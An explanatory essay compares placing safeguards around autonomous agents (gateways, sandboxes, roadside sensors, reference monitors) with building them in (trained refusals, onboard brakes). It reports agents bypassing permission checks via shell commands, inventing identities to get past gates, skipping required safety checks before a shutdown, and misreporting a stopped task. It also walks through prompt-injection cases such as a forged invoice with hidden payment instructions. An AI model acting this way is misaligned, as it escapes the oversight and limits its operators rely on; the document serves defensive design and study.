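# Monitoring autonomous systems from their environment versus building safeguards into them

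## Where a safeguard can sit: in the agent, around it or in its surroundings

An autonomous system, or agent, is a machine or program that works out its own next step towards a goal someone has given it. Examples include robots that carry boxes through a warehouse, self-driving cars, and AI models that book flights or edit code for someone. Agents make mistakes, and some of their mistakes hurt people or destroy things, so the people who deploy them add safeguards. A safeguard can be part of the agent, such as a brake, a laser scanner or a refusal trained into a model. It can also be part of the place where the agent works, such as a camera on a ceiling, a sensor at a crossroads or a filter on a company network.

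### One agent from each field

A low wheeled robot may be carrying a pallet down an aisle just as a worker is about to step out from behind a rack. Most such robots rely on onboard sensors, such as cameras and LiDAR (a scanner that measures distance with laser light). Brorsson, Ceder and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* that these sensors have a limited range and can't see behind large objects. A ceiling camera can see both sides of the rack. The site's owner can therefore protect the worker with a scanner on the robot, a camera above the aisle, or both.

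On a road, another vehicle often blocks the view. *Perception Sharing for Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Using Sensor-Data-Sharing Messages*, a 2026 briefing from the US Federal Highway Administration, describes a live demonstration in Atlanta in which a pedestrian crossed in front of an emergency vehicle, out of sight of an automated vehicle coming up behind. A fixed camera detected the pedestrian, and a roadside unit broadcast the detection by radio. The automated vehicle received the message and yielded smoothly. *Development of a Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Taherpour and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with a dummy. The test vehicle stopped when it had the roadside warning and struck the dummy when it did not.

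IEEE's *Road Side Unit* defines a roadside unit as a fixed wireless device that exchanges data with passing vehicles, though people also use the term loosely for the whole post, including its sensors. The radio communication is called V2X (vehicle-to-everything) because it links vehicles with one another, with roadside equipment and with the mobile devices that pedestrians carry. Engineers use the term cooperative perception when a vehicle combines these messages with data from its own sensors.

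At the centre of an AI agent is a language model, which only produces text. When the task requires a file or a flight price, the model writes a tool call, a request in a set format that names a tool and gives its inputs. An ordinary program called the harness reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result to the model as another message. *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, a page from Florida Atlantic University, puts it this way: "the model never runs anything". The model then writes its next request, and the loop continues until it has no more to make.

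Harness and tools need a common format. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. Its documentation compares it to a USB-C port, one socket for many devices. The US National Security Agency's security guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) traces an example in which a traveller asks an assistant to plan a trip abroad. The model interprets this and writes a structured request, which a client library turns into an MCP message. An MCP server then matches the message to a tool that can look up visas or flights, and the result returns by the same route.

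A gateway is an extra server that a company can put between the agent and its tools. It reads each request and allows it, refuses it or only records it. MCP doesn't require one. The protocol cannot enforce its own security principles, as the NSA guide notes, so access control, approvals and audit logs depend on whoever builds the system.

### Sensing, deciding and stopping

The sensing, the decision that there is danger, and the power to stop the agent can each sit in a different place, and the decision can belong to a person or a machine. In the Atlanta demonstration, the sensing happened at the roadside, but the decision and the brakes stayed in the vehicle, whose software could have discarded the message.

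Cleveland's transit authority used a similar split on its buses. The US Department of Transportation briefing *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Technology* (2024) describes a system that linked 24 buses with radio equipment at three intersections and alerted drivers when a pedestrian on the crosswalk was in the path of the bus. Drivers' reaction time fell from 1.6 to 1.3 seconds. At 30 km/h a bus covers about 2.5 metres in the 0.3 seconds saved, which can easily be enough to prevent an injury. But the kerbside equipment could not brake the bus, so the alert helped only if the driver noticed it.

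A gateway performs all three functions outside the agent. It reads the request, applies its rules and withholds the request from the tool. With a trained refusal, all three happen inside the model, and "stopping" means only that the model does not write the tool call. Mixed arrangements, like those on the road, cannot be described well as "internal" or "external" as a whole. A dispute over whether roadside equipment makes vehicles safer may be about sensing, where a camera with a clear view has an advantage over a car behind a truck. It may instead be about the ability to stop a vehicle, which the roadside equipment in Atlanta and Cleveland did not have.

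### Monitors, gates and records

A monitor observes an agent's behaviour and raises an alarm. Some monitors can also stop the agent, though the Cleveland system could not. A gate checks an action before it happens and can block it.

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a software gateway that Amazon's cloud business sells to companies with AI agents. The gateway checks each request an agent makes to a tool against written rules before the tool receives it. A rule can consider only the request itself, including who is asking, for which tool and with what inputs. It can also consider the session's history, for instance to require an approval before a transfer or keep a running total under a budget. Once a customer attaches a set of rules, the gateway blocks any request that no rule allows.

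Monitors and gates differ in practice in their timing. A monitor checks while the action goes ahead, so a slow monitor may raise its alarm too late to be useful. A gate holds the action back until the check is complete, and if the check is slow, it delays the agent's work before it reduces safety. Gates are easy to add in software, where an agent acts through separate requests and each request can wait. A loaded robot in motion cannot be paused in the same way, and it will have moved another metre by the time a slow safeguard decides.

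Recording is weaker than either. The AWS gateway logs the decisions it enforces, which helps investigators afterwards, but a log alone cannot recover money that has already left the account. A logged refusal also doesn't prove that the action failed. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026), a framework for testing safeguards on AI agents, checks each entry in a safeguard's log against observations from a separate sensor in the kernel, the core of the operating system. It counts a refusal as effective only if the sensor finds no trace of the action. Before each test, it also sends one action that the rules must refuse, and the test begins only after the safeguard has refused that action and the refusal appears in the log.

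Their classification has a separate label, "prevented", for actions blocked by a mechanism outside the rules. An example is a network filter that drops every direct connection, harmful or harmless, without examining it.

### Counting misses and false alarms

Suppose an AI agent can act in ten ways and a gateway can check eight of them. The gateway's coverage, the share of the agent's possible actions that it can check, is 80%. Over a month, 20 of the agent's 1,000 actions are harmful. Fifteen of these go through the gateway, which blocks 12 and lets three pass. The other five don go through it. So eight of the 20 harmful actions succeed, a miss rate of 40%. Someone who studied only the gateway's traffic would count three misses in 15, a miss rate of 20%.

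A false alarm is the opposite error, an objection to something harmless. In a warehouse, it stops a robot for no reason. If 785 harmless actions also go through the gateway and it refuses eight of them, the false-alarm rate is about 1%, but eight of its 20 refusals are wrong. Where harm is rare, a large share of the alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low.

Coverage can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is. Suppose the agent, or someone manipulating it, seeks out the unguarded routes, so that only five of the 20 harmful actions cross the gateway. The gateway is as accurate as before and catches four of the five. Its coverage is still 80%, but it now misses 16 of the 20 harmful actions, a miss rate of 80%. Toyoda and colleagues, who measure coverage, count an action as checked once it crosses the safeguard, whether or not the safeguard judges it correctly.

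### The swap test and the fault test

Two tests sort safeguards by where they sit. The swap test is to replace the agent with a different one and see which safeguards remain. The fault test is to imagine the agent broken, deceived or hostile and consider whether that fault could disable the safeguard.

The swap test classifies a safeguard by whether it stays when a different agent replaces the current one. A ceiling camera stays when the robot is replaced, so it is an environment-side safeguard. A bumper leaves with the robot and a trained refusal leaves with the model, so both are agent-internal. A gateway stays, like the camera. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) says that customers' security teams can set the rules without modifying the agent's code.

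A component can survive the swap but no longer be useful. *Scaling Managed Agents* gives an example from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had added a routine to its harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could work with. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the routine no longer helped. The routine was not a safeguard, but a safeguard designed around one agent's faults can become outdated in the same way, with worse results.

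The fault test often gives a different answer from the swap test. A bumper wired to cut power to the motors directly is independent of the robot's software, so it keeps working if the navigation software crashes. If the bumper's signal goes through the navigation computer instead, the same crash disables it. Both bumpers get the same result on the swap test because both leave with the robot.

Anthropic's engineers changed their system's result on the fault test by moving some credentials. In an early design, the code that the model wrote ran in the same container (an isolated software environment) as the credentials for outside services. An attacker using prompt injection, which means planting text that hijacks the model, could get the credentials by making the model read its own environment. The engineers considered giving each credential narrower rights, but rejected that as the main remedy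 because it assumes limits on what the model can do with a restricted credential, and models keep getting more capable. Instead, they put the credentials out of reach of the generated code. For many tools, a vault now holds the credentials and a proxy fetches them when a call needs them. A hijacked model can still make harmful requests through the proxy, but it cannot steal the credentials.

### Cases where the tests disagree

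Some factory robots at Volvo carry no cameras or LiDAR. As Brorsson and colleagues describe, ceiling cameras locate them, a central computer cluster plans their movements, and a short-range radar and a bumper on board trigger emergency braking. The cameras are environment-side because they stay in place when a robot is replaced. But they are a weak check on the robot's decisions, because those decisions depend on them. If the cluster's map shows an occupied patch of floor as free, the same error sends the robot there and suppresses the warning. The radar and bumper provide the independent check, even though they are on the robot rather than in its surroundings.

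A remote assistant watches an automated vehicle's camera feed from a distant control room and can order the vehicle to pull over. The assistant stays at the desk when the company buys different vehicles, so the swap test gives a clear result. The fault test doesn't, because the assistant sees through the vehicle's cameras and acts through its radio, and a fault in either leaves the assistant unable to see or unable to intervene. If the design brings the assistant in only when the vehicle sends a request for help, no request will come when the software fails to detect that it can't interpret a situation.

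Whether a permission check in the harness is part of the agent depends on how the agent is defined. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the harness and the model together as the agent, so by that definition replacing the agent removes the check, while replacing only the model leaves it in place. "Agent-internal" is the fairer label, although the check sits around the model and not in it. The check is ordinary code, so it applies its rules whatever the model outputs, and it can use a lot of context. Under the Model Context Protocol, for example, the host application enforces consent and holds the full conversation, while each tool server receives only the part it needs. But a harness check can examine only what the harness sends through it. Toyoda and colleagues list 15 routes by which an agent can act, including several that bypass the check, such as a background program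 that keeps running after the approved command has returned.

The most awkward case is a classifier, a separate program that the model's provider runs over the model's written reasoning to flag suspicious passages. The swap test gives different results for the customer and the provider, because a customer who moves to a rival provider loses the classifier, while a provider that releases a new model can keep it, perhaps after retraining. The fault test also gives a mixed result, because the model can't turn the classifier off but supplies its only evidence. If the model reaches a harmful decision without writing out its reasons, the classifier has nothing to flag. Like the remote assistant, the classifier sits outside the agent but depends on it for information.

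Eleven safeguards, by where they sense, decide and stop, and by what happens to them when the agent changes:

| Safeguard | Sensing | Decision | Stopping power | After a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar and bumper on a factory robot | Robot | Robot | Robot's brakes | Leaves |
| Ceiling cameras that steer a robot | Ceiling | Central cluster | Robot's motors, on radio command | Stays |
| Vehicle's own cameras and LiDAR | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle's brakes | Leaves |
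| Roadside camera with V2X broadcast | Roadside | Vehicle | Vehicle's brakes | Stays, but only helps a vehicle with a V2X radio |
| Crosswalk alert for bus drivers | Intersection | Driver | Driver, with the bus's brakes | Intersection equipment stays, radio on the bus leaves |
| Remote human assistant | Vehicle's cameras | Person in a control room | Vehicle's brakes, on radio command | Stays |
| Trained refusal | Model | Model | Model writes no tool call | Leaves |
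| Permission check in the harness | Harness | Harness | Harness | Leaves with the harness, stays if only the model changes |
| Gateway with written rules | Gateway | Gateway | Gateway | Stays |
| Provider's classifier on the model's reasoning | Provider's servers, from the model's text | Classifier | Provider, if it can halt the session | Stays with the provider |
| Kernel sensor that only records | Operating system | None | None | Stays |

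## The case for putting safeguards in the environment

People who argue for safeguards around the agent assume it will eventually do the wrong thing. Many of them work in computer security. Their core argument dates from the 1970s, when the worry was a hostile user on a shared mainframe, and it has four premises.

An agent may be mistaken, manipulated or badly made. Sanchit Mehta's Microsoft article *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (2026) describes a mistake with no attacker involved, in which an agent that had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images sent it to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. Manipulation often takes the form of prompt injection. In *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) advise operators to treat the language model as an untrusted code generator that may follow any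 malicious instruction it reads. Flaws in how an agent is built can be quite ordinary. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents, one of which reported that it had stopped a background task while the process kept running.

A safeguard that the agent cannot reach survives all of these faults. A check that runs beside the agent's own code does not have this protection, because the agent can read the check, edit it or shut it down. With approval prompts switched off, all three of the coding agents that Li and colleagues tested could write to their own settings files. (The experiment did not show whether the programs then obeyed the new settings.)

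One safeguard can also hold many agents to the same rule. Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that if every agent secures itself, developers repeat the same work, the protection varies, and no agent sees more than its own part of a conversation. Their experiment measured how well a shared monitor sorted 1,000 synthetic messages, which doesn't test that argument. The better of the monitor's two language models wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless messages. China's programme of roadside sensors applies similar reasoning to traffic, since one post can serve every equipped car that passes. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, also point out that developers who build a guarantee into an agent's harness must establish it again after each new version, and can't build it into a closed-source agent at all. But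 sharing a safeguard concentrates risk, because a compromised gateway exposes every agent behind it.

The last premise is that people can inspect an outside safeguard without understanding the agent. Anyone can read a list of permitted addresses, for example, even though nobody can tell from a model's weights what it will do. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes two ways to prove a system safe: modelling the particular agent, which ties the proof to that agent's behaviour, or covering every change that any agent could cause. The broader proof requires that the agent can act only through the check.

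### Anderson's reference monitor

That requirement comes from a report for the US Air Force, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972). The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then it had mostly relied on keeping outsiders away from the machine, which doesn't protect against a malicious user who has a valid account and can write and run any program. An AI agent with command-line access is in much the same position as that user.

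Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device. It compares each attempt with a table that has users and programs down the side, resources along the top and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson set three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof, because a program that can alter the mechanism can get past it.
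- It must always be invoked. If some programs may skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it works in every case.

A commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, met none of the requirements. Its hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but the operating system handled programs' input and output with that check suspended. The operating system couldn't serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify and testers had already broken into it. Anderson had little faith in such break-in tests as evidence of safety, since a system that withstands an attack may still be insecure.

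Li and colleagues applied these requirements to defences for AI agents. Rules written into a prompt met none of them. The model may ignore the rules, hostile text in the same prompt can override them, and nobody can verify a neural network's response in advance. Sandboxes on the host computer met all three, as did some rule engines outside the model. But placing a safeguard outside the model was not enough by itself. In all five runs with a live model, Google's Gemini CLI used the command line to write a file outside its permitted folder, and in four of them its file tool had already blocked the write.

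### A network filter and a fenced robot

Suppose a company lets an agent contact only 20 listed internet addresses. The filter is always invoked only if every route to the network passes through it. In the same tests, the web-fetching tools of two agents checked the destination, but a command typed into the shell reached a forbidden host under all three agents. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) closes such gaps with rules in the operating system's kernel. The rules cover both opening a connection and sending a message, over IPv4 and IPv6, and allow traffic only to the gate's own address.

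The filter is tamper-proof only if it runs where the agent has no administrator rights. A person can check a list of 20 addresses in minutes. The code that applies the list takes longer to check, but it is the same for every agent. A set of rules about behaviour grows faster than a list of addresses. The policy in *Tether* (2026), a rule engine for agents, needs 24 rules plus lists of exceptions. Its developers use a language model to look for a proof that no sequence of permitted actions leads to a forbidden state.

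Even a filter that meets all three requirements checks only what it can read. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) offers no guarantees about content hidden inside permitted traffic. If the filter allows traffic to GitHub, a password hidden in a GitHub comment can get through.

The same requirements apply to a welding robot behind a fence, with a switch that cuts power to the motors when the door opens. The safeguard must cover every way in to be always invoked, so the fence has to enclose everything the arm can reach, and an opening for a conveyor belt needs its own sensor. A technician may also be inside when a colleague shuts the door, so the restart button belongs outside, where whoever presses it can see the whole enclosure.

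The door switch should bypass the robot's controller, like a bumper wired straight to the motors. A person is more likely than the robot to tamper with the switch, perhaps a worker who tapes it down to save time. The system is easier to verify than software because a door, a switch and a relay have few states, and an inspector can test each one without reading the robot's code. But the inspector must know how far the arm reaches and how quickly it stops, so a replacement robot with a longer arm requires a new inspection.

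### Microsoft's four layers

Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent, which uploaded the screenshot, investigates and repairs faults in customers' cloud systems. In its first design, the harness, the tools, the credentials and the code the model wrote all shared one machine. Microsoft's engineers rebuilt it after four incidents, none of which involved an attacker.

In one incident, the agent's GitHub token expired during a test. The agent read the harness's source code, worked out the login procedure, got a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens for later. The first layer, sandboxing, therefore puts the tools and the model's code in a small virtual machine with its own kernel and keeps the harness outside. The agent can install packages and start processes freely inside the virtual machine, but its network traffic can go only to approved destinations, so an attempt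 to upload a screenshot anywhere else would fail.

The second layer keeps credentials out of the sandbox. A list of approved destinations is a weak defence against theft, because a thief can often send a stolen password to a site that the agent has to reach anyway. Microsoft's tools receive a placeholder, which a proxy at the boundary exchanges for the real credential. Each placeholder works once, for a single tool call, destination and operation. Anthropic's vault also keeps credentials away from generated code, though its engineers put less weight on narrow permissions. Secrets can still reach the agent in ordinary data. In another incident, the agent found a customer's credential in a code repository, repeated it in its report and stored it in memory with a reminder that it was off limits. Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes recognised secrets before the model reads them.

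Neither layer would have prevented the remaining incident. The agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. When the logging service failed after the third check, the agent recalled a similar case that had turned out fine and shut the machine down anyway. It was permitted to use that command, so the third layer governs which actions the agent may take without approval. At present the agent may read freely, a person must approve every change, and deletions are blocked. Microsoft is building a separate guard that scores each action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence for it is, so that low-risk changes can go ahead unattended. The guard sits outside the agent's reasoning, but its judgements are still harder to verify than a list of addresses.

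The fourth layer limits the agent according to who is using it. Several people share the agent, so a user with read-only access could ask it to make a change, or plant something in its memory that later influences an administrator's session. Security engineers call a program misused in this way a confused deputy. In Microsoft's design, the caller's role determines which tools, memory and credentials a session has before the model starts to reason. The agent can't extend the caller's authority, though the environment can restrict it further.

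Microsoft admits to two gaps, both now closed. The agent could use another channel to reach an action that was blocked in one tool, so the safeguard was not "always invoked". An outside tool server could also change what it offered after Microsoft had approved it, and the protocol could not detect this. The article gives no count of incidents before and after the redesign, so it is better evidence for the reasoning behind the redesign than for its results.

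### NVIDIA's line between proposing and deciding

NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* (2026), by the chip maker's safety and security teams, appeared after a summer in which several organisations reported that models had left their test environments. It draws a similar boundary between two kinds of control. Prompts, trained safeguards and harness logic are "behavioral controls", which influence what an agent tries to do. Identity checks, isolation and enforced policy are "infrastructure controls", which limit what it can do. NVIDIA's rule is "Above proposes; below decides", meaning that the agent proposes actions and the infrastructure controls beneath it determine which are allowed.

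By this rule, the harness is a poor place for a guarantee. Developers design harnesses so that others can modify them, and harness logic often relies on assumptions that stop being true when the model improves. NVIDIA wants the boundary in place before the agent starts, with the harness, its plugins and its tools all inside, because an agent might not use a protected environment offered as one more tool. A sub-agent gets its own enclosure, with limits it cannot exceed. A warning signal, such as a score for unusual behaviour, may reduce an agent's permissions but never add to them.

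NVIDIA concedes that a policy can itself be wrong. It also says that when a control fails, the system should move to a safer state approved in advance. For a physical system, this may mean continuing under control rather than stopping abruptly, since a vehicle that stops in a motorway lane is still unsafe.

Microsoft and NVIDIA both sell what they recommend. Microsoft has charged customers for Azure SRE Agent since September 2025, as Jain announced in *Enterprise-Ready and Extensible* (2025), and Microsoft's *Security overview* lists isolation and secretless credentials among the product's features. NVIDIA's enclosure for agents, OpenShell, is free and open source, but the company also sells hardware for the same job. VentureBeat reports that the security firm Palo Alto Networks enforces its rules on NVIDIA's BlueField processors. This commercial interest is a reason to look for measurements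 from other sources, though it doesn't refute the argument, which Anderson made with no such product to sell.

### What a monitor can enforce

A perfect reference monitor would still have limits. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program step by step and halting it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and reference monitors work this way. Their decisions can draw on what the program has done so far, but not on what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

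Schneider proved that such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so by a definite step, after which nothing the program does can undo the violation. "Send no messages after reading a file" is a safety property. A monitor can enforce it with just two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It moves to the second state when the program reads a file, and from then on halts the program if it tries to send a message.

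A monitor can't enforce the rule that every customer who pays receives the service. The service could still arrive however long a customer has waited, so the monitor can never detect a violation. It can stop the seller from doing anything else after taking the money, but it can't make the seller deliver.

A deadline gives a rule a definite moment of violation, but a monitor may still be unable to enforce it. If the rule is that no user may wait more than ten seconds, the monitor can detect when ten seconds have passed but cannot stop time from passing. To be enforceable, a rule must be a safety property, and the monitor must also control whatever would break it. A safeguard that monitors a moving robot has only partial control of that kind.

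Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends the result to AI agents that use tools. A gate can enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, because it can add up the payments and refuse any that would exceed the limit. It can't enforce a rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, because it can't reverse a payment once it has been sent, and refusing the payment would also block cases where a confirmation would have followed. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) describes some rules about an agent's purpose as unenforceable for similar reasons, since the same email with the same attachment may serve the user or a thief.

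### The cost of tight limits

A monitor that enforces a stricter rule than intended also enforces the intended rule. In the extreme case, it blocks every action, including every harmful one. Critics of safeguards in the environment say that practical systems drift toward blocking too much, and good evidence supports this criticism.

Ray ran a small AI agent through 949 test episodes with and without a gate. The stricter of two gates cut successful attacks from 4.7% of episodes to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A lighter gate blocked 12% of calls and only slightly reduced task completion, but successful attacks fell only to 3.2%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Blocking can also lead an agent to take other harmful actions. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), which calls the burden of enforcement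 the "verifier tax", describes models that invented user identities to get past a check, or found another unsafe method after a gate blocked the direct one.

Microsoft argues that an agent can be given more freedom when its environment sets firm limits. An agent saves little work if a person must approve every step, whereas an agent in a sealed sandbox can run any code. This argument is plausible for investigation and testing, but Microsoft has not yet shown that it holds for changes to live systems, because a person still approves each one.

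Hempel and colleagues, who work at universities, offer a better-supported reply. Their monitor, KAIROS, surrounds an unmodified agent and can allow an action, refuse it, or postpone the decision. Suppose a web page tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its work. The script may be harmless, so the monitor lets the agent continue with a provisional copy of the files. When the script runs and tries to send out a private key, the monitor blocks the transfer, and a language model reviews the record and discards the script.

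On AgentDojo, a set of office-style tasks with planted attacks, a monitor that could defer decisions to a reviewing model cut successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. When no attack was present, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks with the monitor and 82.7% without it. A strict version, which refused everything that could not be approved under its written policy, stopped about as many attacks, but the agent completed only 42.7% of the tasks. Much of the drop in completed tasks in this test therefore came from having to decide too early. However, a monitor that waits relies on the reviewing model, which reads untrusted text and which an attacker may be able to fool.

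Postponement also requires an action that can wait. A change to a file can sit in a provisional copy for an hour, but if the agent needs the answer to a web request before it can continue, the monitor has to approve or block the request immediately. A robot's movement down an aisle has no provisional version. A fence around the robot avoids the problem by keeping people out, but nobody can use the floor space inside while the robot is running.

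## The case for building safeguards into the agent

Companies that train AI models put much of their safety work into the model, and makers of robots and self-driving cars rely heavily on onboard sensors and brakes. They argue that the agent is usually in the best position to prevent harm, though few of them think outside protection is useless.

An onboard safeguard goes wherever the agent goes. The Atlanta demonstration worked because someone had installed a camera and a radio at that spot, and most roads have neither. Similarly, a coding agent on a student's laptop has no security team to run a gateway for it.

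An onboard safeguard also needs no radio link. A car at 100 km/h covers 2.8 metres in a tenth of a second, so a short delay in a roadside warning leaves less distance to brake, and if the message is lost, the car gets no warning. Engineers put a warehouse robot's scanner and emergency brake on the robot for the same reason.

The agent also usually has the most context about its own actions. A gateway may receive only a finished request, while the model that wrote it has read the conversation, the documents and the results of earlier steps.

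Finally, a model that declines a harmful goal at the start has no reason to look for a way around a gate. A gate blocks a harmful step only after the agent has chosen it, and the agent still has the goal that led to it. The agent may then try another route, like the models that invented user identities to get past a check.

### The end-to-end argument

An earlier version of the claim about context comes from network engineering. Saltzer, Reed and Clark's *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984) argued that only the programs at either end of a network can perform certain functions completely, because the network lacks the necessary information. Partial versions inside the network can still be useful, but the paper described them as "justified only as performance enhancements".

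"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses a file transfer as its main example. A program on computer A reads a file from disk and splits it into packets, which the network carries to computer B. A program there reassembles the file and writes it to disk. The network can check every packet for damage on the way. But A's disk may misread the file, a program may garble it in memory, or B may crash halfway through writing. These errors happen outside the network, so even a perfect network would not prevent them.

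The remedy is a check that covers the whole transfer. A stores a checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents. After writing the file, B reads it back from disk, recomputes the checksum and sends the result to A. If the two numbers differ, A sends the file again.

Some programmers at MIT trusted a network that checked packets on each link. The network didn't check data while it sat in the memory of the computers joining the links, and one of those computers developed a fault that swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes. The fault corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to correct them by hand from old listings.

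The network's own checks still matter for speed. If one packet in 1,000 goes wrong, a file of 1,000 packets arrives intact 37% of the time, but a file of 10,000 packets does so only about once in 22,000 attempts. The end-to-end check would catch every bad copy, but the transfer might never finish. Repairing packets along the way makes the end-to-end check practical by reducing how often the whole file must be resent.

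### From file transfer to safety

Part of this argument applies well to autonomous systems. A component in the middle can't fully perform a function that depends on information it doesn't have, however well it is built. The paper applies the same reasoning to delivery receipts. A network can confirm that a message reached the other computer, but the sender usually needs confirmation that the computer acted on it. A gateway's log of refusals has the same weakness.

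The claim that the middle layer only improves performance applies poorly to autonomous systems. A file transfer can fail harmlessly because computer A still has the original and can resend it, but a car can't undo hitting someone. A network that repairs nine of ten bad packets saves time, whereas an outside safeguard that stops nine of ten harmful actions prevents nine harms, even if it can never catch the tenth.

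The argument also assumes that the ends are trustworthy. Both computers in the example are trying to deliver the file, but an AI agent may itself be faulty or hijacked. In *A critical review of “End-to-end arguments in system design”*, Moors treats trust as an important criterion for deciding where a function belongs. Rickard recounts in *The End-to-End Principle in System Design* that Clark returned to the subject in 2000 because the internet had by then filled with people who might not act in one another's interests.

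The agent may not be the "end", either. The paper calls its argument "not an absolute rule, but rather a guideline" (quoted in Witchel's 2025 lecture notes, *End-to-end Arguments in System Design*) and warns designers to identify the end points carefully. In a telephone call, for instance, the ends are the two people, and a listener who misses a word can ask the speaker to repeat it. When an agent acts for someone, that person may be the end, which would make the model another component in the middle.

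### One payment request with two meanings

Suppose Ana keeps a small company's accounts, and an AI agent with a payments tool helps her with invoices. The agent sends the tool a request to pay €4,800 to the account ending 7731, with the reference "invoice 2291".

In one version of that Monday, Ana tells the agent to pay a supplier that has just changed banks, after phoning to confirm the new account. In the other, she asks only for a summary of the week's post. One attachment is a forged invoice with a line of white text telling any AI assistant to pay it immediately, and the agent complies. The two payment requests are identical, and the same agent sends both with the same credentials, in a session that Ana opened.

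A filter that reads only the request has to treat both alike, because a fixed rule gives the same answer to the same input. Refusing at random doesn't help, because a filter that refuses a share *r* of such requests will on average stop that share of both the forged and the genuine payments. Suppose 1,000 of these requests arrive in a year and ten are forged. Allowing them all costs the company €48,000. Refusing them all avoids that loss but blocks 990 genuine payments. Refusing half at random loses €24,000 on average and blocks about 495 genuine payments.

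The agent's conversation contains the missing evidence. It shows that the instruction to pay came from Ana in the first case and only from the attachment in the second. But the agent was open to the attack only because it reads attachments, so its wider context also gives attackers a way to manipulate it.

The agent also can't see some of the evidence. If a fraudster answered Ana's call, the agent would have a clear instruction from the right person and would pay the fraudster. The bank might catch the fraud, since it could see that forty companies had all started paying the same new account that morning.

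### Giving the filter more context

A filter can check more than the request. The easiest addition is the caller's identity, which the AWS gateway can already take into account. Checking identity would stop a junior colleague from paying anyone, but it can't distinguish between Ana's two sessions.

The harness could also record where each value came from and block any payment to an account number found in an attachment. This would stop the forgery, but it would also stop the genuine payment if Ana made an ordinary request like "pay the attached invoice". A list of approved supplier accounts solves that problem, as long as someone checks and updates the list whenever a supplier changes banks.

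A more elaborate filter would have a second language model read the whole conversation and judge whether Ana wanted the payment. This would more or less be a second agent guarding the first. The results for KAIROS suggest that a reviewing model can stop most attacks without blocking most of the work. But the company has to pay for a second model to process the same material, and the payment can't go through until the review finishes. Another program also holds Ana's correspondence, which is the kind of sharing the Model Context Protocol tries to limit. And because the reviewing model reads the white text too, an attacker can write instructions for both models.

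Alternatively, the payments tool could send the amount and the account number to Ana's phone and wait for her approval. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 approvals a year would take a little over eight hours, which is reasonable for payments. Approvals would work poorly for a coding agent that runs hundreds of commands in an afternoon, because whoever approves them will soon stop reading them.

### Training on written principles

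Model developers want their models to make this kind of judgement themselves, and they start by writing down how the models should behave. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models now take more consequential actions, so they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

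Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the revised Spec's five values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A "chain of command" settles conflicts between instructions. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within both. A new subsection explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. This context distinguishes Ana's two requests. Earlier editions already gave instructions inside an attachment or a web page no authority by default, so a model that followed those editions would treat the white text as a fact about the invoice, not as an order.

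Anthropic's constitution for Claude explains its reasoning and relies mainly on Claude's judgement, with a short list of things Claude must never do. Such a document affects a model's behaviour only through training. In a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it. Engineers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model picks the better of two answers by the same principles, and its choices provide the reward for further training. The trained model tends to follow the principles even without seeing them.

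OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. White text on a forged invoice is an easy case, but a real supplier's email announcing a new bank account is hard to judge because fraudsters send the same email.

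### Measured resistance to planted instructions

Developers also train models directly to resist prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing against one another. OpenAI uses the attacker to find weaknesses in other models and make them more resistant. The company built it partly because its latest models had already reached top scores on the commonly used tests.

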